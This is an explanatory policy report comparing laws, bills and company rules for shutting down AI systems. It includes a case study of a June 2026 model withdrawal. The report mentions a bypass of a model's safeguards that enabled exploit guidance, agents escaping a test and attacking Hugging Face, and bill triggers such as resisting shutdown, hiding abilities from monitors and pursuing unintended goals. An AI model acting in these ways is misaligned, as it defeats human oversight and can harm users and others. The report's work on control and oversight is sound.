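| EU AI Act | High-risk systems in use; sale or supply of systems and models | Overseers and organisations using a system; authorities for sale and supply | Risk or breach of the rules |
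| California AI Transparency Act | One licensee's use of a system | The provider, within 96 hours of discovering the change | The licensee removes the system's ability to label its output |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | A service or its illegal output | The provider; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct faults, or serious circumstances |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | A service | The provider or regulators | Major security threat, or refusal to correct faults |
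| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system in operation | The head of any central government agency can require it | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | An operator's violation | The science minister | Breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | A system in operation | Developers, providers or authorities | Serious incident |

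Only the EU AI Act, the older Korean act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop an AI system that is already running. Korea's trigger is most like that of a household emergency stop, because it depends on danger to a person and can apply to developers, providers and users. But any central agency can request a stop, and no dedicated body exists to carry it out. Perez doubts that this process would work in a real emergency.

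None of the seven laws specifies how the companies behind an AI assistant should coordinate a stop. None provides for officials to order a halt at the companies' servers, the chips inside them or their power supply. Only China's 2026 measures require the company to keep records when it stops a service. The laws don't specify who may approve a restart or what evidence that person needs. By contrast, a Japanese gas meter checks for leaks before it restores the gas.

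The company often decides for itself whether the conditions for stopping a product or model have been met. An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system in the EU must monitor it for risks using the provider's instructions, and may have no independent way to discover a fault that the provider missed.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The US has no dedicated law for stopping AI systems, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to similar effect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave a second version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security flaws and show how to exploit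 them.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to do so. A business whose home assistant relied on Fable 5 might have had no longer than that to find a replacement.

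Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government published neither the order nor a specific national-security finding. Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the bypass, and the government checked that it worked. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

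The stop was fast because neither model was open-weight and one company controlled access to both. The restart also followed sensible steps, with a repair, a check and then a gradual return. However, an order aimed at foreign users cut off Americans too, and export law gave the government no procedure for weighing the danger of a model against the harm of losing it. Export law would presumably also work poorly against a danger that came only from users in the US.

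### Proposals in California and Congress

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to be able to fully shut down a model, its training and any modified versions under their control. They would have had to decide in advance when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

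The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also give the government power to order a stop. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it on July 23. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after any of four kinds of incident:

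- The system, or someone else, interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- The system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns $500 million a year from its AI system, so 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from that system.

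Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave the kill switch with the companies. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent on September 16 and Rand Paul objected. A single objection blocks unanimous consent, but the Senate can still take up the bill through its ordinary process.

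Two days later, Newsom signed executive order N-9-26. According to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026), it gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend, among other things, whether developers should have to build shutoffs that outsiders can test. The order itself placed no shutdown requirement on companies. The state released its recommendations on November 18, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Newsom now supports letting the state order a shutdown directly, a power that SB 1047 did not include.

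| | SB 1047 | House bill | Senate bill | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models whose training cost over $100 million and used very large amounts of computing | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Advanced models sold in the US | Safety standards for all AI developers; proof of shutdown for large systems |
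| Trigger | Conditions set by the developer | One of the listed incidents has occurred | The system becomes uncontrollable | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
| Who can order a stop | The developer | Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer | The state |
| Testing | Yearly outside audit | No regular test; the government checks after an order | None reported | Developers demonstrate shutdown; independent auditors test models |
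| Restart rule | None | None | None reported | None in the state's summary |
| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed | In a House subcommittee | Fast-track attempt blocked | No law yet |

The trigger and the role of auditors in the last column come from Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Legislators can propose bills starting December 7. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

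California's plan is the only one of the four that clearly requires developers to prove in advance that their shutdown works. This is like a proof test on a thermal cut-out, and its value depends on how independent the tester is. A staff member of the auditing organisation METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The recommendations therefore include licensing auditors and possibly having the state assign them to companies.

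The House bill might not have allowed an order in either of the summer's two best-known incidents. It probably wouldn't have allowed one in June, when researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards but the model had not resisted shutdown, hidden anything or caused large losses. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The bill excludes events during structured testing, and lawyers could argue about whether the test had ended once the agents reached the open internet.

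A dangerous fault in a home assistant might not qualify either. If a model misread heating requests in thousands of homes, officials would have to wait until it had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage, unless they treated the fault as a loss of control. Until then, the appliances' own cut-outs would have to protect people.

### Company rules

The main safety policies of the leading AI companies mostly cover decisions made before a model is released. According to Perez, Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind's policy provides for withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's policy requires it to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability without adequate safeguards. None of these policies commits the company to build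 a way to interrupt a model already in use.

A company may also halt only some of its work on a model. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long either change would take to reach every user. That delay is comparable to a machine's stopping time. But the standard does not require developers to build a way to turn features off if none exists.

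Two newer documents cover how AI models themselves should behave. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027. OpenAI's October 2026 update to its Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its models' behaviour, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Microsoft's shutdown rule is more specific, so it should be easier to test.

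Neither document replaces a stop control that the model can't alter.

### Arguments about mandatory shutdown powers

Supporters of a legal duty argue that companies shouldn't get to choose whether their most powerful systems have a working stop. In Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. Companies also lose money when they withdraw a model, which gives them a reason to wait for more evidence. Perez found that technology was missing in most incidents of physical harm, and a legal duty to maintain and test the stop would address that problem.

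The June withdrawal gives even people who distrust the government another reason to support legislation. Officials have already used a law written for a different purpose to take a model away from all its users. A dedicated law could require them to give reasons, limit the order and explain how the company can restore service.

A government could misuse such a power, for instance to punish a company that had criticised it or to help a competitor. The House bill offers limited protection. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The company would also have to check that each order was genuine, without relying on the AI system it was about to stop.

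Kennedy's bill avoids giving the government a switch, but it leaves the decision to stop a model with the company that profits from it. California's recommendation that the state step in when a company refuses to act is a reasonable compromise if officials don't have to wait long for the refusal.

Klaassen and Frazier also object that it remains unclear who should use a kill switch and when. The House bill is clearer about who than about when. Read literally, its definition of a loss of control could include an assistant that saves energy by keeping a house cooler than its owner wants. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown in such a case, but companies might still have to report thousands of minor faults. Mills notes that too many reports could hide the serious ones, while a narrow definition could miss new kinds of danger.

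In the Senate, Paul raised an objection about people who depend on AI, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds would exempt most small medical programs, but a hospital's software may run on a large model that the bill covers. The Secretary would have to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill doesn't guarantee that any particular hospital or household has a backup.

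Perez proposes emergency orders that name the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary. Each order would set the conditions for a restart and allow a prompt appeal. These limits would address much of the concern about misuse. They would give less protection to a family whose heating depends on the model, so product law would still have to require a local backup.

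Some researchers would build the time limit into AI chips, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. Like the heater command that expires after 60 seconds, this would work even if nobody noticed a danger in time to send a stop order. But if the renewal service failed or someone misused it, every model on those chips could stop at once, including models that people rely on for medical care.
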